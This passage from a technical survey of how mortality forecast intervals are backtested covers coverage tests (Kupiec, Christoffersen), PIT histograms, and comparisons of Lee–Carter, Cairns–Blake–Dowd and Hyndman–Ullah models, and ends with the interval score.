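| Japan | 100% | 100% | 38.2% | 95.1% | 5.1 |
| Norway | 94.0% | 100% | 23.8% | 99.5% | 10.2 |
| France | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 1.6 |
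| Germany | 61.5% | 44.3% | 59.3% | 72.5% | 1.5 |
| Austria | 71.7% | 24.6% | 32.9% | 55.0% | 4.1 |

For life expectancy, both models' intervals were usually too wide. Lee–Carter coverage was above 90% in 13 of the 16 countries and AR(1) coverage in 14, and coverage was often 100%. The likely reason is that Meseguer kept wars and epidemics in the fitting data, while the forecasts covered the peaceful years after 1979. The French series begins in 1899, so its estimated volatility reflects two world wars, and its average interval for life expectancy was 10 years wide. Austria and Germany, whose series begin after the Second World War, have narrower intervals and far more misses.

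At 65 and over, the intervals had the opposite fault. Lee–Carter coverage was below 80% in 14 of the 16 countries and averaged 59% overall. The American rates that Meseguer tabulates show how this can happen. Between 1959 and 1979 the log death rate fell by 0.72 for infants and by 0.12 at ages 95 and over. Lee–Carter therefore estimates a response to the index about six times smaller at the oldest ages, and since the index is the only source of uncertainty, the interval on the log scale is about six times narrower too. Yet during the 1970s the yearly change in the log rate varied about twice as much at 95 and over as it did for infants. In a small country such as Norway, chance variation in the number of deaths at these ages lowers coverage further.

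Lee–Carter coverage in the United States was worst at ages 20–64, at 59%. The death rate at 30–34 rose by about 15% between 1980 and 1994, probably because of AIDS, and then fell by 27% in four years, while the rate at 70–74 declined steadily. A model with one index cannot easily produce a rise at one age and a fall at another.

The AR(1) model did better at the old ages, but its intervals for ages 65 and over were wider in every country, up to 11 times as wide in Finland. Its coverage averaged 90.5% over the 16 countries, almost exactly the nominal 90%. That average is as misleading as Lee and Miller's 97%, because ten countries had coverage above 90%, mostly close to 100%, and others were as low as 55%.

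Good coverage of life expectancy also didn't ensure good coverage of the ratio of survivors aged 65 and over to those aged 20–64, which matters to pension systems. The Lee–Carter intervals for this ratio contained over 95% of outcomes in eight countries and under 60% in the other eight. Meseguer concluded that the AR(1) model was the more conservative choice for a public pension programme. That is reasonable if the main danger is false confidence, but in Austria and Germany the AR(1) intervals for the ratio contained only 25% and 58% of outcomes.

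### Kupiec's test of the number of misses

Some of these coverage figures are so bad that they need no test, but others are harder to interpret. The 99.8% coverage for American life expectancy comes from a single miss in 276 forecasts, at a horizon of one year. Meseguer gave the 23 horizons equal weight when averaging coverage. Whether 99.8% is compatible with a 90% interval depends on how many independent trials the 276 forecasts represent.

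The standard test comes from banking. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, wanted to check banks' estimates of the loss they would exceed on, say, 1% of trading days. Let p be the nominal probability of a miss, n the number of forecasts and x the number of misses. If misses are independent and the nominal probability is right, x has a binomial distribution, and the test compares the nominal rate with the observed rate x/n:

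$$LR_{uc} = -2\ln\frac{(1-p)^{\,n-x}\,p^{\,x}}{(1-x/n)^{\,n-x}\,(x/n)^{\,x}}$$

The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence of hits and misses at the nominal rate, and the denominator is its probability at the rate that fits the sequence best. If the two probabilities are close, the statistic is near zero. In large samples the statistic has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test rejects the nominal rate at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 3.84. Statisticians call this a test of unconditional coverage because it uses only the total number of misses.

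The American one-year forecasts had one miss in 23, which gives a statistic of 1.01 at p = 0.1, so the intervals pass. In 13 of the other countries, the one-year Lee–Carter intervals for life expectancy had no misses in 23 to 25 forecasts. The statistic is at least 4.85 for these countries, so the test rejects their intervals as too wide. Treating all 276 American forecasts as independent would give a statistic of 49.3, an overwhelming rejection, but mostly because it counts the same 23 years repeatedly.

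### Twenty years of forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has made 20 one-year-ahead forecasts with 95% intervals, which is more than most backtests include. The expected number of misses is one. The statistic for each number of misses is as follows.

| Misses | Observed coverage | Test statistic | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.05 | pass |
| 1 | 95% | 0.00 | pass |
| 2 | 90% | 0.83 | pass |
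| 3 | 85% | 2.81 | pass |
| 4 | 80% | 5.59 | reject |

A model passes the test if its observed coverage is between 85% and 100%, which means at most three misses in 20 forecasts. A correct model would have four or more misses only 1.6% of the time, so the test rejects correct models less often than its nominal 5% rate, but it also passes more bad ones. If the true coverage is 85%, the model misses three times as often as it should, but has only a 35% chance of four or more misses and so passes almost two times out of three.

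Intervals that are too wide pass even more easily. Zero misses gives a statistic of 2.05, so even intervals of 0 to 150 years would pass every time. The test rejects a 95% interval for being too wide only after 38 forecasts without a miss. A 90% interval needs only 19, which is why the test could reject some models on this ground with Meseguer's data.

More forecasts help a good deal, provided they are independent:

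| Independent forecasts | Misses that pass | Chance of rejection if true coverage is 85% | Chance of rejection if true coverage is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–3 | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 1–6 | 64% | 61% |
| 100 | 2–9 | 94% | 74% |

Kupiec pointed out that his test has little power to detect a wrong model. He had banks in mind, which collect about 250 daily outcomes a year, while a mortality forecaster collects only one. Using many ages or countries helps less than it seems to, because a mild winter or an epidemic moves their death rates together.

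### Christoffersen's test for clustered misses

A model can also have the right number of misses but have them clustered in time. If its intervals are too wide in quiet periods and too narrow in turbulent ones, misses come in runs, and during a run users have much less protection than the nominal coverage implies. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most earlier work tested only the overall rate, and developed a framework for testing conditional coverage, which requires the probability of a miss to equal p at every point in time, whatever has just happened.

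The version in common use looks at whether one miss makes another more likely. Call π₀₁ the probability of a miss after a hit and π₁₁ the probability of a miss after a miss. If misses don't cluster, both equal a common rate π. With n₀₁ counting the hits followed by a miss, n₁₁ the misses followed by a miss, and similarly for n₀₀ and n₁₀, the statistic is

$$LR_{ind} = -2\ln\frac{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\;\pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}$$

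where each probability is replaced by its observed frequency. The full test adds this to Kupiec's statistic and compares the sum with 5.99, the 5% critical value for two degrees of freedom.

For example, three misses in 20 yearly forecasts pass Kupiec's test with a statistic of 2.81. If the misses come in years 4, 10 and 16, the clustering statistic is 1.13 and the total is 3.94, which also passes. If they come in years 10, 11 and 12, two of the three follow another miss, so the clustering statistic rises to 5.27 and the total to 8.08, which is a rejection. Coverage is 85% in both cases. With so few misses, the chi-squared approximation is rough, and moving a single miss can change the result.

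### Why long-horizon misses cluster anyway

Christoffersen's test suits one-step-ahead forecasts, where a correct model's misses are independent. At longer horizons, overlapping forecasts share most of their shocks and so tend to miss together. When the model is correct and the drift is known, a ten-year forecast that misses its 95% interval has about a 59% chance of being followed by another miss the next year, compared with 5% if the forecasts were independent.

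The clustering test rejects even a perfect model when applied to such a series. Kupiec's test is unreliable too, because the number of misses varies far more than a binomial count would. Many twenty-year records will contain no misses, and a few will contain a long run of them.

The most direct remedy is to keep only forecasts that don't overlap, but it uses up data quickly. Twenty years allow only two separate ten-year forecasts, and Kupiec's test then rejects a 95% interval only if both miss. If the model's true coverage is 85%, both miss about 2% of the time. Collecting twenty separate ten-year forecasts would take 200 years, almost the whole length of the Swedish series, and leave little data for fitting the model.

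Another approach keeps all the forecasts and accounts for their overlap by including the correlations between misses up to h − 1 years apart in the variance of the miss rate. These correlations are hard to estimate from a short record. To check for clustering, one can test whether a miss makes another miss more likely h years later, since forecasts that far apart share no shocks.

Simulation is probably the best option for mortality models, because they already generate random futures. The forecaster takes the fitted model as true, simulates a few thousand artificial histories, and runs the same overlapping backtest on each, refitting the model every time. If the real backtest has more misses than 95% of the artificial ones, the intervals are too narrow. This comparison accounts for the overlap, the uncertainty of the drift and the correlation between ages. However, simulation adds no information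 to the record, so twenty years of data may still be compatible with almost any model.

### Width and the size of a miss

Despite these problems, the low coverage at the oldest ages is convincing evidence that the Lee–Carter intervals are too narrow there. It appears in 14 of 16 countries, the shortfalls are mostly large, and the model leaves out a source of variation that is visible in the data. Coverage tests can support this conclusion when there are far more misses than overlap and chance would produce. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that intervals are wide enough, particularly when the record is short.

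Coverage also counts every outcome inside an interval equally, however wide the interval is. At ages 65 and over in Finland, the AR(1) intervals contained 97% of outcomes and the Lee–Carter intervals 55%, but the AR(1) intervals were 11 times as wide. Kupiec's statistic depends only on the number of forecasts and the number of misses, and Christoffersen's adds only the order of the misses, so neither can be used to judge whether the extra coverage justified the extra width.

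Coverage tests also count all misses equally. If a 95% interval for life expectancy runs from 80 to 84 years, outcomes of 84.1 and 90 both count as misses, even though the first would barely affect an annuity provider and the second could make it insolvent.

For this reason, Meseguer reported average width alongside coverage and proposed preferring an interval that is both narrower and has higher coverage than its rivals. The rule is sensible but seldom identifies a better model, since wider intervals usually have higher coverage. It also ignores where the interval is centred. For American life expectancy, both models had 99.8% coverage and the AR(1) intervals were 7% narrower than Lee–Carter's, which slightly favours AR(1). But AR(1)'s point forecasts had an RMSE 41% larger than Lee–Carter's, and both sets of intervals were so wide that the larger errors caused no extra misses.

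## Testing the whole distribution: six models for men in England and Wales

A coverage test checks a forecast distribution only at the two ends of one interval, so the middle can be badly wrong without changing the count of misses. To test more of the distribution, *Backtesting Stochastic Mortality Models* (Dowd, Cairns and colleagues, 2010) sets out a framework for judging forecasts several years ahead and applies it to six models of death rates among men aged 60–89 in England and Wales. Most pension payments fall at these ages.

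### Six models from two formulas

Three of the models forecast the log death rate. The most general of them, by Renshaw and Haberman, adds a cohort effect γ to the Lee–Carter model and lets each age respond to it differently:

$$\log m_{x,t} = a_x + b_x k_t + c_x\,\gamma_{t-x}$$

Without the last term, this is the Lee–Carter model. If b and c are each the same at every age, it is the age–period–cohort model.

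The other three forecast the logit of the probability of death:

$$\log\frac{q_{x,t}}{1-q_{x,t}} = \kappa^{(1)}_t + \kappa^{(2)}_t(x-\bar x) + \kappa^{(3)}_t\big[(x-\bar x)^2-\hat\sigma^2\big] + \gamma_{t-x}$$

where σ̂² is the average of (x − x̄)² over the ages used. The first two terms alone make up the Cairns–Blake–Dowd model. One extension adds the cohort effect, and another adds both the cohort effect and the third term, which lets the line bend with age.

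Cohort effects help models fit past mortality in this population. Cairns (2013), in *Modelling and Management of Longevity Risk*, shows that the Lee–Carter model's errors for these men form the diagonal bands typical of a cohort effect. The errors of the extension with both extra terms look close to random.

### Four backtests

Early versions of two of the framework's four parts appear in the conference slides *The Cairns-Blake-Dowd Model* (Cairns, Blake and Dowd, 2008).

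In the slides' shrinking-horizon test, models fitted to data from 1960–1980, 1961–1981 and so on all forecast the death rates of 2004. The forecasts should converge to the observed rates as the horizon shrinks, without large jumps.

The lengthening-horizon test keeps the jump-off year fixed and compares a single forecast with outcomes at longer and longer horizons. This shows whether outcomes move steadily towards one edge of the intervals, as they do when the drift is wrong.

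The slides show 19 forecasts from the rolling test, each five years ahead. The 1960–1980 fit forecasts 1985, the 1961–1981 fit forecasts 1986, and so on.

The last test uses the full forecast distribution and asks how probable a rate as low as the observed one was.

### Five similar models and an unstable one

Dowd and colleagues found that the models performed adequately on most of the backtests and that five of them differed little from one another. The Renshaw–Haberman model was the exception, because its forecasts were unstable.

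The similarity of the five models doesn't prove that they are equally good. According to the 2008 slides, no model was obviously better, because ordinary year-to-year noise obscured effects as subtle as a cohort effect. Cairns later concluded that the complex models fitted the past much better, but that out of sample they neither clearly beat the simple ones nor clearly lost to them. The data have also changed. In 2012 the Office for National Statistics significantly revised its population estimates at higher ages for 2001–2011, so some of the death rates in a test that ends in 2004 would be different today.

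The instability probably arises because a person's year of birth is the calendar year minus their age. A forecaster can add an upward trend to the cohort effect, remove the same trend from the time index, adjust the age terms, and get the same fitted rates. In the age–period–cohort model, a fixed convention determines how to divide the trend. In the Renshaw–Haberman model, the responses vary with age, so these adjustments change the fitted rates, but the change can be very small. Very different divisions of the trend then fit almost equally well, and one more year of data can shift the estimate from one to another.

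The division matters because forecasters project the two terms differently. If the log death rate falls by 0.02 a year, one fit might put all of that in the time index, while another has the index falling by 0.03 a year and the cohort effect rising by 0.01 per year of birth. The two fits agree exactly within the data. But if the youngest people in the data were 60 at the jump-off year, men aged 65 twenty years later were born 15 years after the last observed generation. If the forecaster holds the cohort effect at its last value, the second fit leaves out 15 × 0.01 of increase, and its forecast death rate for these men is 14% lower than the first fit's. *Backtesting stochastic mortality models by prediction interval-based metrics* (Scognamiglio and Marino, 2022) avoided the problem by fixing c at 1 for all ages.

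Some revision is normal even for a perfect model. If a forecaster estimates a random walk's drift from n yearly changes, and the next change differs from the expected one by s, the forecast for a target year h years away moves by

$$s\left(1+\frac{h-1}{n+1}\right)$$

With 20 changes and a target 24 years away, that is 2.1 times the surprise. On the American figures used earlier, a typical surprise changes the death rate by about 3% at an age with a response of 0.05, so revisions of about 7% a year are unremarkable for a target that far away. Revisions should shrink as the target gets nearer. Jumps of 14% between neighbouring jump-off years would need another explanation.

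### Why parameter uncertainty widens the intervals

Dowd and colleagues ran the models with and without allowance for error in the estimated parameters, and the intervals that allowed for it were wider. This follows from how variance adds up. If θ stands for the parameters and y for the future death rate,

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y\mid\theta)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta]\big)$$

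A forecaster who treats the estimates as exact keeps only the first term, the future shocks. The second term measures how much the central forecast would move if the parameters took other values consistent with the data, and it can't be negative. To include it, a simulation draws a new set of plausible parameters for each possible future.

When the drift is estimated from 20 yearly changes, an interval that accounts for both shocks and error in the drift is 12% wider than one for shocks alone at five years ahead, and 48% wider at 24 years. Error in the estimated volatility, age responses and cohort effects widens it further. *Facing up to uncertain life expectancy* (Dowd, Blake and Cairns, 2010) found the same effect in forecasts of life expectancy for the same population.

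In the working-paper abstract of *Backtesting Stochastic Mortality Models*, the group called forecasts that include parameter uncertainty "more plausible". In the published abstract, it said only that their intervals are wider. The weaker wording is safer, since wider intervals are an improvement only if the narrower ones missed the actual outcomes too often.

### Computing and reading PIT values

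The probability integral transform, or PIT value, is the probability that the forecast gave to a result no higher than the one observed. Suppose a ten-year forecast for men aged 75 has a median death rate of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale, and the observed rate turns out to be 0.035. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the PIT value is

$$u=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.035-\ln 0.040}{0.10}\right)=\Phi(-1.34)=0.09$$

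The forecast gave a 9% chance to a rate this low or lower. If the forecast is a set of simulations, the PIT value is the share of simulated rates at or below the observed rate. When 450 of 5,000 simulated rates are at or below 0.035, the PIT value is 0.09.

It takes many PIT values to judge a forecaster. If the forecasts are correct, outcomes fall below the 10th percentile 10% of the time, below the 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. The PIT values are then uniform between 0 and 1, and a histogram of them should be flat. The table shows the PIT values that normal forecasts with various faults would produce over a very long record.

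| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT 0.4–0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | flat |
| Standard deviation half what it should be | 26% | 10% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Standard deviation twice what it should be | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | humped |
| Median one standard deviation too high | 39% | 12% | 1% | slopes down to the right |

If the forecast intervals are too narrow, many outcomes fall in the tails and fill the end bars of the histogram, while intervals that are too wide leave most outcomes near the middle. If forecast death rates are too high, observed rates repeatedly fall in the lower part of the forecast distribution.

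Pooling ages can hide the type of error a model makes. If its median is one standard deviation too high at half the ages and one standard deviation too low at the other half, each end bar of the pooled histogram holds 20% of the values. The histogram is then U-shaped, as it would be if the intervals were too narrow, even though their width is right and the age pattern is wrong. It is safer to draw a histogram for each age group before pooling them.

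The 2008 slides contain a rough version of this check for the basic Cairns–Blake–Dowd model. They give four undefined counts at each age, which are probably the numbers of outcomes below the interval, below the median and above the interval, followed by the number of forecasts. At 85, ten of 19 outcomes were below the median, as a good forecast would produce. At 75, 16 were. At 65, ten were below the whole interval. The slides also give 20 of 19 below the median at that age, which must be an error. No outcome at any of the three ages was above the interval. The histograms for 65 and 75 would therefore slope down to the right, because men's death rates were falling faster than the model predicted. According to the slides, all the models had trouble with this change in trend.

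### Tests of uniformity

Standard tests can check whether PIT values are further from uniform than chance allows. A chi-squared test compares the number of values in each histogram bar with the expected number, but with 20 forecasts and ten bars the expected number is only two, which is too few. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't use bars and instead measures the largest gap between u and the share of PIT values up to u. For 20 independent values, it rejects uniformity at the 5% level when this gap exceeds 0.29.

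That works better for detecting bias than for detecting the wrong width. In a long record, the forecaster whose median is one standard deviation too high has a gap of 0.38, so 20 forecasts are often enough to detect the bias. The forecaster whose standard deviation is half the correct size has a gap of only 0.16, and the critical value doesn't fall that low until there are about 70 independent forecasts.

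A more sensitive test of the forecast distribution's width converts each PIT value u into the normal score z = Φ⁻¹(u). If the forecasts are right, the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With 20 independent scores, a test of the variance detects a forecaster who uses half the correct standard deviation about 99% of the time. The same group applied tests of standard normality to the models' fitted rates in *Evaluating the goodness of fit of stochastic mortality models* (2010), and no model did well on all the tests.

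All these tests assume independent values, but values from overlapping forecasts are not independent. If a correct model with known drift makes 20 ten-year forecasts from successive jump-off years, the average of their normal scores varies as much as the average of 2.4 independent scores. A 5% test of whether the mean is zero then rejects the model about half the time. By the same calculation, the 19 five-year forecasts in the slides are equivalent to about four independent ones. Sixteen of 19 outcomes below the median would be very strong evidence against a model if the forecasts were independent, but four independent outcomes would all fall below a correct median one time in 16. The remedies are the same as for Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests, mainly comparing the result with simulated histories that have the same overlap.

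A forecast can have a perfectly flat histogram without being the most informative one. Suppose severe and mild flu seasons are equally common, and the log death rate among the old changes by −0.05 after a severe season and by +0.01 after a mild one, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. One forecaster knows which kind of season it was, and another knows only that the two are equally likely. Both state correct probabilities given what they know, so both have uniform PIT values. But the informed forecaster's 95% intervals are 0.078 wide, while the other's are 0.126 wide.

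### Three windows on Italian data

The models were so hard to separate in England and Wales that the choice of backtest might decide which one performs best. To check this, we can use Maccheroni and Nocito's backtests of the Lee–Carter and Cairns–Blake–Dowd models, which applied three window designs to the same Italian data. The table gives the RMSE of the death probabilities at ages 57–90, multiplied by 1,000, for the two designs they summarise with this measure.

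| Years forecast | Men: Lee–Carter | Men: Cairns–Blake–Dowd | Women: Lee–Carter | Women: Cairns–Blake–Dowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2014 | 5.96 | 6.25 | 2.74 | 4.01 |
| 1995–1999 | 3.86 | 3.21 | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| 2000–2004 | 5.32 | 4.70 | 3.69 | 4.11 |
| 2005–2009 | 4.55 | 3.73 | 3.01 | 3.66 |
| 2010–2014 | 2.99 | 2.50 | 2.19 | 2.29 |

For women, Lee–Carter is better in every period except the first five-year one. For men, Lee–Carter has a slightly smaller error over the single twenty-year period, but Cairns–Blake–Dowd is better in all four five-year periods. The forecasts for 1995–1999 and 1995–2014 come from the same fit to 1975–1994, so at least between those two periods the change in ranking is due to the horizon and not to the fitting data.

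The reversal may be an artefact of the error formula. Maccheroni and Nocito divide the squared errors by "residual degrees of freedom", to allow for the models' different numbers of parameters, but don't give the values. A five-year forecast of 34 ages has 170 cells. If they subtract each model's free parameters from this number, they subtract 86 for Lee–Carter and 40 for Cairns–Blake–Dowd, which would inflate Lee–Carter's RMSE by 42% and Cairns–Blake–Dowd's by 14%. Without the adjustment, Lee–Carter would then have the lower RMSE in all four short periods for men as well. Such a penalty makes sense for errors within the fitting data, where extra parameters always improve the fit, but not in a backtest, where too many parameters already make the forecasts worse.

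The remaining design uses a shrinking horizon. Maccheroni and Nocito compared 19 forecasts of 2014 and found that they changed sharply as the fitting window moved by a year at a time. Fits to 1984–2003 forecast death rates that were far too high, especially at old ages, while fits to 1985–2004 had this problem to a lesser degree. Maccheroni and Nocito suspect that the causes are the sharp rise in mortality in 2003, when Italy had a very hot summer, and the generation born during the First World War, whose influence fades as the early years drop out of the window.

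The random walk supports the first explanation. As in the earlier example of an unusual last year, the error grows with the horizon. By 2014, eleven years on, it is 1 + 11/19, or 1.58, times its size in 2003, so if the heat raised death rates by 5% in 2003, the forecast for 2014 would be 8% too high.

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on one window can average the forecasts from a rolling and an expanding window with equal weights, as Chen and Shang (2026) propose in *Age-specific demographic modeling and forecasting*. Averaging wouldn't have removed the 2003 problem, because both windows end in the same year.

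### Plausibility as a further criterion

Because the backtests didn't identify a best model, the group also looked for criteria that don't depend on outcomes. *Mortality density forecasts* (Cairns, Blake and colleagues, 2011) assessed six models by whether their forecasts were biologically reasonable and robust to the choice of sample period, and whether the predicted uncertainty was plausible at each age.

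The case for such criteria is that a model can backtest well and still go wrong beyond the test period. Suppose a model forecasts a death rate at age 65 that starts at 0.010 and falls by 1% a year, and a rate at 70 that starts at 0.016 and falls by 3% a year. The forecast still looks ordinary after ten years, but after about 23 years the rate at 70 drops below the rate at 65, which few demographers would accept. A ten-year backtest would not detect this problem, though it would fall within the period a pension fund has to forecast.

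A similar check is whether a model's uncertainty is plausible. The Lee–Carter model gives narrow intervals at ages where mortality has improved slowly. There is no biological reason why slower improvement must mean less uncertainty, and Meseguer's results for the oldest ages suggest that it does not.

These judgements can be criticised as subjective, and the people making them had a stake in the answer, since Cairns, Blake and Dowd invented one family of the models they were judging. Past experience is also a poor guide to what is plausible. In 1980, a forecaster relying on the previous twenty years would probably have called the coming fall in men's death rates at 65 implausible. In the 2008 slides, ten of 19 outcomes fell below the model's interval.

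The objection is strongest against biological reasonableness, but a forecaster can replace part of that judgement with a count, such as the number of simulated futures in which death rates fall with age after 60. Robustness is easier to measure, by refitting the model with one more year of data and recording how far the forecasts move. But someone still has to decide how much movement is too much, and a forecast that ignored new data would be perfectly stable. These checks are better suited to ruling models out than to ranking the ones that remain. Cairns used them this way when he advised against using the Renshaw–Haberman model in practice, except with extreme caution and by experts.

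## Interval width and the interval score: five countries and the age distribution of deaths

Coverage tests and PIT histograms check whether stated probabilities were right, but a forecaster can pass them with intervals too wide to be useful. Two comparisons from Monash University measured the coverage of a large set of mortality models, and the second also measured the width of their intervals. The first, *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy* (Shang, Booth and Hyndman, 2011), compared five versions of the Lee–Carter method with five versions of the Hyndman–Ullah method. It gave one-year-ahead forecasts with 80% intervals for men and women in 14 countries, for every year from 1975 to 2004.

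The table shows results for men from six of the ten methods, averaged across countries with population weights. Errors in death rates are on the log scale, and a positive bias means the forecast rates were too high. The coverage gap is the absolute difference between empirical and nominal coverage, in percentage points.

| Method | Mean absolute error, log rates | Bias, log rates | Coverage gap, rates | Mean absolute error, life expectancy (years) | Coverage gap, life expectancy |
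|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 0.351 | −0.272 | 59 | 0.66 | 22 |
| Lee–Miller | 0.075 | +0.007 | 51 | 0.18 | 43 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 0.074 | +0.030 | 17 | 0.43 | 15 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, data from 1950 | 0.067 | +0.020 | 41 | 0.26 | 26 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, robust | 0.102 | +0.033 | 17 | 0.68 | 13 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, weighted | 0.065 | +0.025 | 15 | 0.25 | 20 |

The Lee–Miller method is a Lee–Carter model that uses data from 1950 onward and starts from the last observed rates. The robust version of Hyndman–Ullah ignores outlying years, and the weighted version gives recent years more weight.

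For death rates, the weighted Hyndman–Ullah method had the smallest errors and the best coverage, but Lee–Miller was the least biased. Shang and colleagues consider Lee–Miller's low bias mostly an artefact, because one-year errors of opposite sign cancel when averaged over years. For men's life expectancy, Lee–Miller had the smallest errors. The robust method had the best coverage even though its point forecasts were the second-worst of the ten, because its intervals were wide enough to contain the outcomes even when their centres were well off.

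When the Hyndman–Ullah method used only data from 1950 onward, its point forecasts for men improved, but the coverage of its 80% intervals for death rates fell from 63% to 39%. The earlier, more turbulent years had probably been widening the intervals.

### What the extra coverage cost

Shang and colleagues did not report interval widths, but Shang (2012), in *Point and interval forecasts of age-specific life expectancies*, reported them for the same ten methods and four simpler ones. One of the simpler methods is a random walk with drift that extrapolates life expectancy at each age without forecasting death rates. The test covers 1988–2007. The results here are for one-year forecasts for women, averaged over ages and the 14 countries, with 80% intervals.

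| Method | Mean absolute error (years) | Empirical coverage | Average half-width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee–Carter | 0.42 | 37% | 0.30 |
| Lee–Miller | 0.17 | 62% | 0.17 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 0.36 | 96% | 1.14 |
| Hyndman–Ullah, weighted | 0.20 | 100% | 5.39 |
| Random walk with drift | 0.16 | 99% | 0.99 |

The Hyndman–Ullah methods mostly had better coverage than the Lee–Carter methods, and their intervals were wider, in part because they allow for more kinds of error. The Lee–Carter intervals allow for error in forecasting the index and for leftover variation at each age. The Hyndman–Ullah intervals allow for errors in six time components instead of one, and also for error in the average age profile and chance variation in the observed rates.

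Some of the wider intervals were far wider than the forecast errors required. The weighted method missed by 0.20 years on average, but its interval extended 5.39 years on either side of the forecast. If its errors were normally distributed, an 80% interval would have needed to extend only about 0.33 years on either side.

The coverage gap barely penalises intervals that are too wide. For an 80% interval, the gap can reach 80 points if the interval is too narrow but only 20 if it is too wide. Shang points out that the gap is also the same for 70% and 90% coverage. Lee–Miller and the random walk therefore have similar gaps in the table, 18 and 19 points, even though the random walk's intervals are almost six times as wide.

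One advantage of the gap over average coverage is that errors in opposite directions can't cancel between countries. The robust method's coverage for women averaged 80.5%, almost exactly the nominal level, but it was 23% in Sweden and 100% in Canada. Its average gap of 19.5 points reflects these errors.

### A rule based on coverage and width

Scognamiglio and Marino judged coverage and width together for men and women aged 60–89 in Australia, England and Wales, Italy, Japan and the United States. They fitted seven models to 1960–2000 and forecast 2001–2019. Six are the models that Dowd and colleagues had tested on England and Wales, except that the Renshaw–Haberman model uses the simplified cohort term mentioned earlier. They include the two extensions of the Cairns–Blake–Dowd model, here called M6 (with a cohort effect) and M7 (with a cohort effect and a curve in age). The seventh model,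 M8, is a variant of M6 in which the cohort effect's influence changes with age.

Scognamiglio and Marino first compared how well the models fitted past data, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. In their table, Renshaw–Haberman has the best BIC in six of the ten populations and M7 in the other four. (The text names M8 as the best fit for American women, which contradicts the table.) Renshaw–Haberman and M7 mostly forecast poorly. Renshaw–Haberman never had the smallest mean squared error in 2001–2019, and M7 did only for men in England and Wales. M8 had the smallest error in four populations and Lee–Carter in three. For Japanese women, M7 had the best fit but the worst forecast, with a mean squared error 81 times that of M8.

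They then computed 95% intervals that allow for uncertain parameters. For this they simulated new death counts from the fitted model, refitted the model to each simulated data set and projected each refitted version forward. For each age they recorded the share of the 19 outcomes that fell inside the intervals and the average width of the intervals. Their rule is to prefer model k to model j if

$$\text{coverage}_k > \text{coverage}_j \quad\text{and}\quad \text{width}_k \le \text{width}_j$$

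A weaker version allows equal coverage, which is useful because several models' intervals often contained all 19 outcomes. The strict version can't rank two such models, even if one has intervals half as wide.

By this approach, M8 was the best model in 12 of 30 comparisons (ten populations at ages 65, 75 and 85), and Renshaw–Haberman was best in eight. Renshaw–Haberman's result is surprising given its poor point forecasts, and may have the same cause as the robust Hyndman–Ullah method's good coverage.

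The rule cannot rank two models when one has higher coverage and the other has narrower intervals, which is the usual situation. For Shang's one-year forecasts for women, it leaves seven of the fourteen methods unbeaten, with coverage from 62% to 100% and half-widths from 0.17 to 5.39 years. It doesn't even rank the random walk above the weighted Hyndman–Ullah method, whose intervals are more than five times as wide, because the latter's coverage is one percentage point higher, though the target was only 80%.

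Scognamiglio and Marino noticed that the first rule leaves some pairs unranked and added a second rule to rank them. But as printed, the second rule's two alternative conditions are identical and repeat the weaker form of the first rule, so the same pairs remain unranked.

The other problem is that the rule has no target for coverage. For a 95% interval and 19 outcomes, 18 hits is as close to the nominal level as possible, yet the rule always counts 19 hits as better than 18. Scognamiglio and Marino say they want every outcome to fall inside the interval. They also compared the models with a statistical test on coverage alone and concluded that M8 and the age–period–cohort model were superior in this respect, although an interval from 0 to 1 for every death probability would have done better than both.

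The rankings also rest on little evidence. A single outcome changes the coverage at a given age by 5.3 percentage points, and all 19 forecasts start in 2000, so misses tend to occur together.

### The interval score

The interval score avoids these problems by putting width and misses in the same units. Shang and Haberman (2025), in *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths*, take it from work by Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α and an outcome y, the score is

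$$S_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l-y)\,\mathbb{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y-u)\,\mathbb{1}\{y>u\}$$

Lower scores are better. The first term is the interval's width, which always counts toward the score. The second term adds a penalty if the outcome is below the interval, and the third adds one if it is above. Each penalty is proportional to the distance between the outcome and the nearer limit. The multiplier 2/α is 40 for a 95% interval and 10 for an 80% interval, because a miss is more serious when the forecaster claimed it would be rare.

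Suppose two forecasters give 95% intervals for a death rate per 1,000, one from 9 to 11 and the other from 8 to 12.5. If the rate turns out to be 11.5, the first interval misses by 0.5 and scores 2 + 40 × 0.5 = 22, while the second contains the rate and scores its width, 4.5. If the rate is 10, both intervals contain it and score 2 and 4.5. The narrow interval's score is 2.5 points better when both contain the rate and 17.5 points worse in a miss like the first case, so it needs seven successes to make up for one such miss.

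The multiplier isn't arbitrary, since it makes the score proper. Consider raising the upper limit of a 95% interval by a small amount. The width always increases by that amount, while the penalty falls by 40 times that amount if the outcome is above the limit. The two effects balance if outcomes exceed the limit one time in 40, or 2.5% of the time. In general, the expected score changes with the upper limit at the rate

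$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\,\mathbb{E}\,S_\alpha = 1-\frac{2}{\alpha}\,P(Y>u)$$

This is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2. Raising the limit improves the expected score below that point and worsens it above. The same argument puts the lower limit where P(Y < l) = α/2. A forecaster who wants the best expected score should therefore report the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles they believe in.

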